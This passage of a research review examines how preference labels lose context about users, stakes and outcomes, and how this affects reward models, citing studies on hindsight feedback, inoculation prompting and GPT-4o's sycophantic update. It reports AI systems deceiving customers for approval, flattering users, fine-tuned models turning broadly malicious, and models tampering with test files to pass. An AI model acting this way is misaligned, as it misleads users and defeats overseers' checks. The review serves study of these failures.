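The two accounts of disagreement also lead to different predictions. Zhang and colleagues compared different people at one time, while Ghafouri and colleagues compared the same people's answers at different times. To test the predictions at little expense, a developer could combine these approaches by repeating a small share of items, some unchanged and some with an added sentence about who is asking and why. If annotators become consistent once they know that the child is two years old, their earlier answers reflected missing information in the question.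 If their answers still vary, they probably had no settled preference to record.

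## Who was the answer for, and what was at stake?

Prompts often leave out facts like the child's age, so annotators have to guess them. A prompt is underspecified if it lacks the information about the user or the purpose needed to decide which answer is better. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and alertness may suit most people, but not someone with high blood pressure.

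The annotator has to choose anyway, and can only do so by picturing someone, as the nurse pictured a toddler. The form has no field for that person, so the label doesn't record them.

The labels therefore depend on how often annotators imagine each kind of user, not on how often each kind of user asks. If $q(c)$ is the share of annotators who picture a user of kind $c$, answer A wins

$$\Pr(A \text{ wins}) = \sum_c q(c)\,\Pr(A \succ B \mid c)$$

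of its comparisons. Suppose A explains in plain words how antibiotics work and B explains it technically. If 70% of annotators picture a beginner and choose A, while the rest picture a medical student and choose B, the reward model scores A 0.85 higher. If 70% of the people who really ask are medical students, labels from those people would have put B ahead by the same amount.

### How often the user is missing

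Malaviya and colleagues measured how common such prompts are in 3,580 queries from five datasets that researchers use to compare language models. Most of the queries came from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labeled the queries by type, and a query could have more than one.

| Type | Example | Share of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs? | 76.2% |
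| Closed-ended | What is the capital of France? | 27.5% |
| Subjective | Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century? | 18.7% |
| Incomplete | What is the best team in the league? | 18.3% |
| Ambiguous | What is a transformer? | 1.9% |

Open-ended requests allow many good answers, but answering them doesn't always require facts about the user, so the researchers' other count is more useful here. They used three AI models to classify whether each query needed more context, and all three classified 1,881 queries, or 53%, as needing it.

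AI models also make assumptions when a prompt is underspecified, which can hide the problem from annotators. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested coding models by having them write ten programs for each of a set of short, underspecified tasks. For 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the version of the test, all ten programs behaved identically. An annotator who compares two of these programs sees the same reading of the request twice, so the label can't record a preference for a different one.

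Chatbots' default answers may also suit some users better than others. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o answer questions without information about the user, then had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant each answer would be to various people. The answers seemed to suit Westerners, people with higher incomes, and young or middle-aged adults best. Human ratings of 25 queries per attribute correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income, so the income finding is the least reliable.

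For AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering, the missing information may be a rule. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares agents given full instructions with agents given incomplete ones. When the goal was unclear or missing, the completion rate fell by 57 percentage points, which anyone would notice. When a constraint was missing, agents completed slightly more tasks than with full instructions, but every completed run broke the constraint. An annotator who also didn't know about the constraint would see only that the task was finished.

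### Imagining the user and being the user

Search engine companies faced this problem before chatbots existed, because they pay people to judge the results of strangers' searches. Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, tested how well those people stand in for the searcher. They collected 23,530 searches that paid assessors in the United States had made for personal reasons and submitted from their own Google history.

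Each assessor later saw two lists of ten results side by side and chose the one they would prefer if they were "the user issuing the query". For each search, its owner and five other assessors from the same pool made this choice, and none of them were told whose search it was. In five experiments, the researchers deliberately made one list worse, for example by moving lower-ranked results up, so they knew which list was better on average.

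Owners chose the better list more often than the other participants did in all five experiments. They might have done so by recognizing results they had seen before, but they still did better in an experiment designed to limit this. It showed everyone Google's top result followed by either its 12th to 20th results or its 42nd to 50th, so neither list looked like the original page.

A sixth experiment tested a real change to Google's search algorithm. Assessors who had to imagine the searcher rated the change fairly negatively, but the owners' ratings and the measurements from live traffic were both roughly neutral. Google could have rejected a harmless change by relying on the first group. This is a single case, and the researchers couldn't publish what the change was. They also cite an earlier study by Voorhees, which found that using judgements from people other than the topic's author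 made little difference to the relative ranking of search systems.

The owners were ordinary assessors from the same pool, with no special training, so their advantage presumably came from knowing what they had wanted and knowing something about the subject. An annotator who judges a stranger's chatbot prompt lacks both kinds of knowledge.

### Telling the annotator who is asking

When the real user isn't available, a developer can at least give all annotators the same invented one. Malaviya and colleagues did this with follow-up questions and answers. For example, the questions about a five-day itinerary in Switzerland covered the budget, the preferred activities and whether the user was travelling alone. AI models wrote the questions and possible answers, and GPT-4o picked one consistent set of answers per query. The 1,881 queries had about nine questions each. When 251 people checked 154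 queries, a majority considered about 76% of the questions important and 90% of the answer sets realistic.

The researchers then compared three pairs of chatbots in three settings. In the first, neither the chatbots nor the judges had the context. In the second, only the judges had it. In the third, both had it. For each pair of chatbots in each setting, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, which gives 2,700 human ratings. Five AI models also acted as judges.

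Agreement between human judges rose by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points when the judges had the context but the chatbots didn't, and none of the three increases was statistically significant. When the chatbots had it too, agreement rose by 3.0, 5.3 and 8.7 points, and only the last increase was significant. Agreement between AI judges rose significantly in all six comparisons, by up to 10.9 points.

Judges agreed little in any setting. The experiment measured agreement as the average share of judges who sided with the majority, which is high even when judges choose at random. Three judges choosing at random between two answers would score 75%, or 63% if a tie were a third option. The actual figures ranged from 66% to 76%. With 100 examples per comparison, the experiment could also easily have missed a real gain of a few points.

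The next table shows how often each chatbot won, as a percentage of the answer pairs with a clear majority. The rest were ties.

| Chatbots compared | Judges | No context | Context for judges only | Context for judges and chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40 to 49 | 41 to 51 | 53 to 33 |
| | AI | 39 to 53 | 54 to 46 | 68 to 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59 to 38 | 46 to 36 | 56 to 24 |
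| | AI | 47.4 to 47.1 | 45 to 55 | 75 to 24 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39 to 54 | 37 to 50 | 49 to 34 |
| | AI | 55 to 39 | 47 to 53 | 64 to 36 |

The second setting is the relevant one for labels because the answers are the same as in the first and only the judges' knowledge changes. The AI judges reversed their ranking of all three pairs, although they had rated Claude and Llama almost level in the first setting. The human judges reversed none, but their verdicts shifted, most visibly for Claude and Llama, where ties rose from 4% to 18% and Claude's lead shrank from 21 points to 9. The human judges did reverse two rankings in the third setting, but they were judging different answers, so those reversals may only show which chatbot was better at using the context.

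Both groups of judges also gave different reasons when they had the context. GPT-4o sorted their written explanations, and the share that relied on surface qualities, such as style, tone or length, fell by five to seven percentage points.

However, people who received the context also had to check each answer against every follow-up item before choosing a winner. The AI judges had instructions to pick the answer that satisfied more of the items. Some of the added agreement, and some of the shift away from style, could therefore come from using a checklist rather than knowing the user. Giving people the same facts in a short paragraph, with no checklist, would separate the two effects.

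In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators read a written description of a user, then compared two answers to a coding request. They were told to ignore correctness and choose the answer that served that user better. The study collected only 72 judgements, but each is linked to a known user.

### The same advice for a different person

Agreement between judges matters less than how answers affect users nobody had in mind. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) studied this for health and personal finance advice in *Safe for Whom?*. For each of eight themes, such as debt or buying a home, they used Reddit posts to write six questions that anyone might ask. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them.

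People with postgraduate degrees who reported professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients. Each profile listed 14 facts and described someone of low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems that made each other worse, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation.

An AI model, OpenAI's o3, scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely and how severe any harm would be and whether the answer included adequate safeguards. It scored the same answers with and without the client's profile.

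Without a profile, the answers scored about 5 (safe). Once o3 had the profile, they scored 5 to 6 for clients with low vulnerability. For clients with medium vulnerability, the score stayed about the same for financial advice and fell to 4 for health advice. For clients with high vulnerability, it fell to 3 (somewhat unsafe) in both subjects and for all three chatbots.

The scores for low-vulnerability clients did not fall, so o3 wasn't simply lowering scores whenever it was given more text. But Kempermann and colleagues did not check its scores against those of doctors or financial advisers. They also warn that the exact numbers depend on the instructions and the choice of model, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size. It is also unknown whether human annotators would change their scores as much, since people reacted less than AI judges in the chatbot comparisons.

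People who ask for advice usually say something about themselves, which might reduce the problem in practice. In a second study, the researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to the question. They chose the facts for each theme in two ways, using either ten professionals' rankings of relevance to safe advice or 100 regular chatbot users' rankings of how likely they would be to mention each fact.

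The users' and professionals' top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance, so users said they would volunteer most of what the professionals wanted to know. But what people say they would disclose may differ from what they type.

Adding the facts helped only a little. For highly vulnerable clients, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score that o3 gave without the profile. The chatbots received at most five facts while o3 judged the answers against all 14, so part of the remaining gap may reflect needs that the chatbots could not have known about. The study did not test chatbots that had read the whole profile, so the size of that part is unknown.

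An annotator who marks a general answer as safe, like o3 without a profile, doesn't know who the user is. The label then means that the answer is safe for the person the annotator pictured, but training applies it to everyone.

### Feedback before and after the consequences

Even with a full description of the user, an annotator usually judges advice before anyone has acted on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that this creates an incentive for the model to raise people's expectations instead of improving their results. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for feedback.

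Let $U(s)$ be the value to the user of acting on the advice when the facts are $s$. Immediate feedback depends on what the user believes after the conversation, $b(s)$, while hindsight feedback depends on a separate prediction of the facts, $P(s)$:

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s), \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s P(s)\,U(s).$$

The chatbot can change $b$ by what it tells the user, but not $P$, because the program that simulates the outcome doesn't use the conversation to determine the facts.

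Suppose a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution asks a chatbot about the cheapest set. Its resolution isn't listed, and it has a 20% chance of being 8K. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot says the set is 8K and the customer is 95% convinced, the customer expects the purchase to be worth 0.9. If the chatbot says the resolution isn't listed, the customer buys nothing and gets 0. Immediate feedback therefore favours the claim that the set is 8K. The purchase is actually worth −0.6 on average, so feedback given in hindsight favours the honest answer.

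This resembles the case where the software agent hid its error messages and the annotator misjudged what had already happened. But here the customer misjudges what will happen next, so better records of the conversation would not help the customer.

Liang and colleagues tested the idea with simulated shopping. A chatbot had information about the features of three products, and a customer with one firm requirement had to ask about them. Another AI model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, decided what to buy, simulated the outcome and chose which of two shops had given better service. This produced 10,000 training labels for each kind of task, none of them supplied by a person. In the main version of the method, called partial hindsight, the customer learned only whether the product they had bought met the requirement.

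With immediate feedback and a separate reward model, Llama 2 7B received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true utility was −0.71. With partial hindsight, the rating was lower, at 0.41, but the utility was higher, at 0.18. The true utility of a suitable purchase was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so overpaying also lowered it.

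The simulated outcomes did not have to be very accurate. Utility was still 0.12 when the small chatbot model simulated them itself. The effect also appeared outside shopping. On a test of recognizing invented answers, Llama 3 8B scored 0.57 before this training, 0.50 after training with immediate feedback and 0.58 after training with hindsight.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two trained versions of Llama 3 8B. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 right after deciding, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers calculated the regret rate from those choices.

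| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row matters most for the value of a label. People rated the two chatbots almost equally at the moment when annotators normally give feedback and users press a thumbs-up button.

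*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) gives a milder example from a different task. An AI that adapted its arguments to participants' circumstances changed their decisions, but the researchers detected no change in how participants rated it. A developer could not have learned from those ratings that the AI was influencing people differently.

The main weakness of the hindsight study is its training labels. The researchers found that Llama 3.1 70B's choices matched those of the majority of 30 participants in all ten shopping scenarios they tested. Ten scenarios are a narrow check, and shopping is easy to simulate because a product either has the required feature or doesn't. Predicting how medical or career advice will turn out is much harder.

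The chatbot can also exploit partial hindsight. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended a $950 model and called it the only suitable option, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The customer learned that the purchase met the requirement and had no reason to complain. On the researchers' scale, that purchase scores 0.81 instead of 1.

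Consequences that come after the simulation ends are missing as well. The paper proves that with a discount factor of $\gamma$, hindsight of $N$ steps can misjudge the difference between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty, compared with a maximum total of 10. The proof assumes the outcomes shown to the evaluator are correct, so it doesn't cover errors in the simulation.

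### When something real depends on the choice

The participants in the shopping study learned what would have happened, but they didn't spend money or receive a television. We know almost nothing about whether annotators would judge differently if they faced real consequences. Stakes are the least studied kind of context that labels leave out, and no one seems to have run an experiment in which people compare the same chatbot answers with and without real consequences. The nearest evidence comes from economics, other kinds of annotation, and medicine.

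Economists have tested whether people choose differently when the money is real, with mixed results. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes a 2002 experiment by Holt and Laury on gambles. People were more cautious with large bets than with small ones when the payoffs were real, but about equally cautious with both when the payoffs were imaginary. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020), however, found no significant difference between real and imaginary payments when people chose between earlier and later ones, either in their average patience or in how much their answers varied.

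Deciding whether a drug dose is safe enough to recommend is more like a choice about risk than a choice about waiting. If the result for gambles carried over, annotators with nothing at stake would be too lenient towards answers with a small chance of serious harm. This is a guess from an analogy, and the gamblers were risking their own money, while an annotator's mistake harms someone else.

Bonuses give annotators a stake of their own, and here too the findings differ. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) reports that monetary incentives and clear rules improved image labelling. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where annotators corrected AI-suggested labels, offering bonuses to the best performers made no meaningful difference. The annotators' attitude to AI mattered more. Those who disliked AI missed fewer of its errors but also changed more labels that were already right.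 A bonus rewards agreement with whatever the developer counts as correct, so it can't make an annotator care about a danger that the developer overlooked.

Knowing that a choice will train an AI can change the choice. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. Across five experiments, people told that their responses would train an AI to make proposals were more willing to give up money to enforce fair splits. They did this even when they would never face the AI they were training, and they continued in a later session after learning that the training was over.

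According to WashU, the researchers' university, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who played for real but small payments of $1 to $6. The researchers didn't ask participants for their reasons. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests participants may not have been thinking about future consequences at all, and the experiment may simply have brought out a natural dislike of unfair offers.

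*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three follow-up experiments in which people trained an AI to respond to offers instead of making them. Participants rejected unfair offers, even though accepting would have earned them more, both immediately and later. The researchers interpret this as a sign of intuition more than calculation. Dividing a few dollars is very different from judging a chatbot's answer, but the result is a reason to record whether people knew their judgements were for training. Paid annotators usually know this, but users who click thumbs-up may not.

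Medicine offers the closest comparison between real and pretend stakes because researchers can show a doctor the same case twice. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists read breast X-rays in a laboratory, including some they had originally read in the clinic. The radiologists had performed better and differed less from one another in the clinic, where a woman's care depended on the decision.

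Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography* that the radiologists in that study also had computer-aided diagnosis for the clinical readings but not for the laboratory ones. They repeated the comparison with ten expert readers, who each reread 200 of their own past cases, and kept the information available in both settings as equal as they could.

Five of the readers reread the cases both in their own clinic and in a laboratory. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with their original clinical decisions was 0.72 in the clinic and 0.73 in the laboratory. A separate group who read the same images twice under identical test conditions had an agreement of about 0.77, which is the most one could expect. Performance in the tests was, if anything, slightly better than with real patients. The other five readers did not get the women's earlier X-rays. Their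 agreement was 0.69, and their confidence ratings differed more from their original ones.

The comparison had only ten readers, so it could have missed a modest effect of real stakes. Expert readers may also bring their clinical habits to a test in a way that crowdworkers can't. But the comparison suggests that information explains some of what looks like an effect of stakes. The nurse's labels might improve more if she knew the child's weight than if someone reminded her that the child could be real.

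## Does the loss make trained models generalize worse?

Screen layouts, videos of a crash and knowledge of the outcome have all changed the labels people gave, so the claim that labels depend on context is well supported. Whether losing that context makes trained models generalize worse needs separate evidence. A reward model trained without context might give wrong scores when the users or tasks change. A policy might also learn a behaviour that suited the circumstances of the judgement and then show it where nobody wants it.

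Both would be failures of generalization, meaning errors beyond those the model already makes on its training data, which appear with people, prompts or situations unlike those it was trained on. A reward model that ranks the grant answer too low is already wrong about the students in its training data, so that error alone isn't a failure of generalization.

### When the prompt reveals who is judging

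*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats reward modelling as a problem of cause and effect. A reward model has to predict which answer people would have chosen for a prompt they never judged, much as researchers in a drug trial want to know how a patient would have fared on the treatment they didn't receive. Its predictions can be wrong if the labels leave out a confounder, a fact that influences both the prompts people judge and the answers they prefer.

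A data platform can avoid confounding by assigning prompts to annotators at random, but a chat application usually can't, because its users judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialized topics and also like detailed answers full of jargon.

Suppose half of an application's users are clinicians and half are parents. Shown a question containing medical terms, 80% of clinicians would prefer a technical answer, but only 20% of parents would. Clinicians write 90% of these questions. The technical answer then wins

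$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

of the recorded comparisons, and the best-fitting score gap is 1.05 in its favour. If the developer had shown the same questions to all users, it would have won half the comparisons, and the gap would have been zero.

The reward model's scores are right on average as long as clinicians keep writing 90% of such questions. Suppose a hospital puts the chatbot on its website for families. Parents copy terms from discharge letters and write 80% of the questions that contain those terms. The technical answer should then win 32% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of −0.75, but the reward model still produces a gap of +1.05.

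If the developer recorded each user's profession, they could fit a gap of +1.39 for clinicians and −1.39 for parents, and both values would stay correct on the new website. This works only because parents wrote some of the original questions. If clinicians had written all of them, the labels would contain no evidence about what parents want in reply to a technical question. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this requirement overlap, meaning that people with each aim must have some chance of judging each kind of prompt and answer.

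They tested this with a version of Anthropic's comparison data to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added labels for the opposite objective. Each training example included the objective of the judgement, either helpfulness or harmlessness. The researchers varied how often that objective matched the type of prompt. At 50%, the type of prompt did not indicate the objective. At 100%, as in Anthropic's original data, every harmlessness judgement concerned a prompt from the harmlessness collection.

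They trained three kinds of reward model on 30,000 examples each. The basic model received the objective as an extra input. The two-headed model processed the text in the same way for both objectives but calculated a separate score for each. The adversarial model also had two heads, plus a second network trained to predict the objective from the processed text. They trained the main model to make those predictions fail, so that it would ignore clues about the type of prompt.

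The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each model ordered correctly, first when the objective matched the type of prompt and then when it didn't.

| Matching examples in training | Basic | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9 / 60.0 | 66.0 / 62.9 | 66.3 / 63.7 |
| 80% | 63.7 / 56.7 | 67.6 / 58.6 | 67.9 / 61.3 |
| 90% | 64.2 / 55.9 | 67.9 / 56.3 | 68.4 / 58.9 |
| 100% | 64.1 / 54.9 | 67.9 / 53.8 | 68.4 / 53.5 |

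As the match became closer, accuracy on matching pairs rose by two or three points, while accuracy on mismatched pairs fell towards chance. A developer who tested only on data from the same source would have seen an improvement. The adversarial method helped only when some mismatched examples remained.

This is good evidence that reward models confuse people's aims with the prompts they write. It isn't evidence that hiding the context caused the failure, because all three models received the objective in both training and testing. The result instead shows that recording context can't make up for judgements that nobody collected. The mismatched labels came from an AI model, so the drop could be larger or smaller with human labels.

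The experiment also qualifies the earlier result from Siththaranjan and colleagues, whose first models could infer the hidden objective from the prompt. That inference is reliable only as long as each kind of prompt stays paired with the same objective.

Reward models can fail in a similar way even without hidden context. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers for several qualities. They labelled pairs of answers by a fixed rule that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. Then they varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in the training data.

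When truthfulness and instruction following were uncorrelated in the training data, the reward model correctly ordered 64.5% of test pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy on these pairs fell to 59.7% at a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset, and to 57.8% at 0.9. On test pairs like those in training, accuracy stayed between 67.6% and 69.3%.

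When two qualities are strongly correlated, few training pairs separate them. If the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, each answer is better on one of the qualities in half of pairs when the qualities are uncorrelated, but in only 14% when the correlation is 0.9. The labels then contain little evidence about which quality matters more. Hidden context is therefore only one possible reason for a reward model to do badly on new data.

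### New annotators and new datasets

The most direct test is to leave some annotators out of training and then predict their choices. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) did this with 1,287 participants from PRISM and 40 annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, repeating the experiment with 20 random splits of these people into seen and unseen groups.

A standard Bradley-Terry reward model, given no information about the annotators, correctly predicted 64.3% of the choices of PRISM participants whose other labels were in its training data, and 64.2% of the choices of new participants. On the Reddit summaries, its accuracy was 67.8% for both groups. Accuracy was therefore not measurably lower for new people from the same pool.

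This is strong evidence against a general penalty for unfamiliar annotators, but dividing annotators randomly gives both halves the same mix of people. The reward model in the medical example also makes no additional error when the mix is the same. The hidden context could still have lowered accuracy equally for both halves, so equal scores don't show that it was harmless.

*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) reports that language models trained to predict how people rate offensive text had comparable overall performance on datasets they had not seen in training. This suggests that a change of dataset doesn't always make performance much worse, though rating one offensive text is a simpler judgement than choosing between two long answers. Demographic information about the raters helped predict the ratings of groups and whole populations more than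 those of individuals.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) found larger losses for reward models. They took three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, trained models on one dataset, and tested them on the others in the same category. On average, models trained on a different dataset's original labels scored 5.22 percentage points lower than models trained on the test dataset's own labels.

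Individual results vary widely around the average. A Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 ordered 61.0% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs correctly, compared with 72.6% for one trained on Anthropic's own labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, training on its own labels gave lower accuracy (89.3%) than training on Anthropic's harmlessness data (92.6%) or the RAIL dataset (96.5%).

Le and colleagues state that their comparison can't identify any one difference between these datasets as the cause of the losses. The datasets had different instructions and annotators, and leaving out that context might explain the losses, but the prompts and answers differed too. The preferred answers in HelpSteer3 averaged 389 tokens, compared with 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data.

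One rival explanation for poor generalization is that the training data doesn't adequately cover the kinds of comparison in the test. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on the same pairs, relabelled by a single AI model. Accuracy depended partly on how well the training comparisons connected to the kinds of comparison in the test. A reward model trained only on short answers may score long ones badly even if every annotator had the same aim.

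The evidence suggests that reward models can fail badly when people's aims and prompts are no longer correlated, and that they often lose accuracy on other datasets. Nobody has measured how much of that drop in accuracy comes from missing context.

### The same output with a different explanation

Researchers can more easily test whether a policy applies a behaviour in the wrong situation, because they can keep the training outputs the same and change only the prompt's description of the circumstances.

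The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on insecure code written in reply to users who had not asked for it. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively when asked unrelated questions, as *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model.

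Betley and colleagues also trained control models on secure code, and others on insecure code with prompts explaining that it was for a benign educational purpose. Neither group became broadly misaligned. Stating the purpose of the insecure code changed what the models learned from it. A plausible reading is that insecure code with no explanation looks like the work of an assistant that wants to harm its user, while the same code written for a class looks like the work of a helpful one.

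Explaining the code's educational purpose during training mostly limited where the problem appeared rather than removing it. In Tan and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained with this explanation still wrote insecure code about as often as the others. They gave no misaligned answers under the default prompt, but did so a small fraction of the time when the prompt included the sentence "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity."

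Inoculation prompting uses this effect deliberately. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction when people use the model. In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on harmless traits, including playfulness and brevity. In one test, the training signal favoured answers that were both playful and brief, and the training prompts asked for brevity. The trained model became almost as playful as one trained with neutral prompts, but its answers became hardly any briefer.

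Their explanation is that training has less to change if the instruction already produces the trait. Let $T^*$ be the level of brevity that the training signal favours and $T_s$ the level the model shows when the prompt asks for brevity. If a fraction $k$ of the change carries over to ordinary prompts, their brevity changes by about

$$k\,(T^* - T_s).$$

Suppose brevity is scored from 0 to 10, the model normally scores 3, and the training signal favours 8. Training with neutral prompts raises the score by up to 5 points. If the model already scores 7 when the prompt asks for short answers, training with that prompt needs to add only 1 point. With $k = 0.8$, the score for ordinary answers then rises from 3 to 3.8. If the instruction pushed the score to 10, the formula would predict that ordinary answers fall below 3, and Wichers and colleagues did observe this kind of overshoot in some cases.

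This test has a close parallel in human feedback. Suppose annotators favour short answers because they have only three minutes per task. A policy trained on their labels might become brief for everyone, including users with plenty of time. If the training prompt mentioned the time limit, the policy might learn to be brief only when time is short.

The method also works with an automated reward. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models had to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing code, but could also pass by tampering with the file that tested their solution. With an inoculation instruction in the training prompt, both models cheated this way nearly 100% of the time. Once the researchers removed the instruction, the cheating almost disappeared.

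Together, these experiments are strong evidence that stated circumstances affect how a behaviour generalizes. They bear on human labels only by analogy, because the models in the code experiments imitated finished examples and a program decided the reward in the puzzles. The added text also described what the user wanted, while the context of a human judgement includes facts about the annotator, such as a lack of medical training. A language model may be less able to work out how such a fact should change its answers.

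### Describing the evaluator

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) came closer to the case of human feedback in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* by describing the evaluator in the training prompt. They compared this with training on the same data without descriptions. As another control, they shuffled the descriptions among the examples, which kept the same kind of extra text but made it unreliable.

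In one experiment, a small Qwen model checked a user's answers to one-digit additions. A simulated evaluator gave the model a reward of 1 for catching a wrong answer and $s$ for agreeing with it. The value of $s$ varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and represented how easily the evaluator was fooled.

If those values are evenly spread, agreeing with a wrong answer earns an average reward of 1, the same as catching the error. Checking the sum therefore doesn't raise the average reward of a model that can't see $s$. If the model can see $s$, it earns more by catching errors whenever $s$ is below 1. Hiding the context removes the useful part of the training signal, and adding more examples would not restore it.

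After training, the researchers described a strict evaluator with $s = 0$, a value they had not used before.

| Training prompt | Accuracy | Rate of wrongly agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 51.5% | 47.9% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 48.4% | 47.6% |
| Correct descriptions | 73.8% | 21.6% |

The result varied greatly between runs. Six of the nine models trained with correct descriptions learned to use them. The original model already wrongly agreed 47.4% of the time, so training without context barely raised that rate.

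In the other experiment, a biased training set did make the model worse. Harris and colleagues trained a Llama model on responses to political prompts written from four positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then asked it to be unbiased, a description that had never appeared in training. The model trained with correct descriptions was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% without descriptions and 49.4% with shuffled ones. The original model scored 82.0%, so correct descriptions recovered a little under half of the even-handedness lost in the biased training.

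This is the best evidence here that missing context can harm a policy, because the extra text alone didn't help in the shuffled control. But the experiments are small and entirely synthetic. An AI model wrote the political responses and a related model graded the results, which Harris and colleagues acknowledge may have favoured their method. The descriptions were also accurate and directly relevant to the fault, whereas a developer rarely knows that much about human annotators.

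### Changing who supplies the labels

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. They then used DPO to fine-tune seven language models on these ratings, with equal amounts of data from different groups.

Responses from models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those from models trained on men's. Models trained on liberal participants' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was similar. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by about 24 points compared with no fine-tuning, which is about seven times the difference between using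 women's and men's ratings.

The differences did not detectably spread to other qualities. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change the model's emotional awareness. This counts against the idea that every unrecorded fact about annotators produces broad side effects. But each person rated only five responses, so the groups did not rate exactly the same responses, and an AI model scored the results.

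The study also tested different ways of merging ratings. Averaging them reduced toxicity by 22.9 points, while taking the majority vote reduced it by 15.8. Both methods produce a single rating per response, so the gap doesn't come from a difference in the number of responses. It suggests that a policy can benefit from information that a majority vote discards. Using only responses on which everyone agreed reduced toxicity by just 3.9 points, but people had disagreed on 85% of the responses, so this method left very little data.

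### When users' clicks become rewards

The most prominent real case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on Friday 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the following Monday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. Missing context could have contributed to the sycophancy. A user may click thumbs-up because an answer is right or because it agrees with them, and the click doesn't record which. The user also clicks before knowing how the advice will turn out. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

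But OpenAI describes other possible causes too, since the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The same clicks might have done little harm if they had been given less weight. OpenAI has not published results from versions with one change removed, so we can't tell how much the clicks contributed, let alone how much their missing context did.

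The episode is better evidence about testing. OpenAI let a small number of users try the update and compared their clicks, preferences and usage with those for the old model. The results looked good, although some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. If users approve of an answer because it flatters them, measuring their approval again won't reveal the problem.

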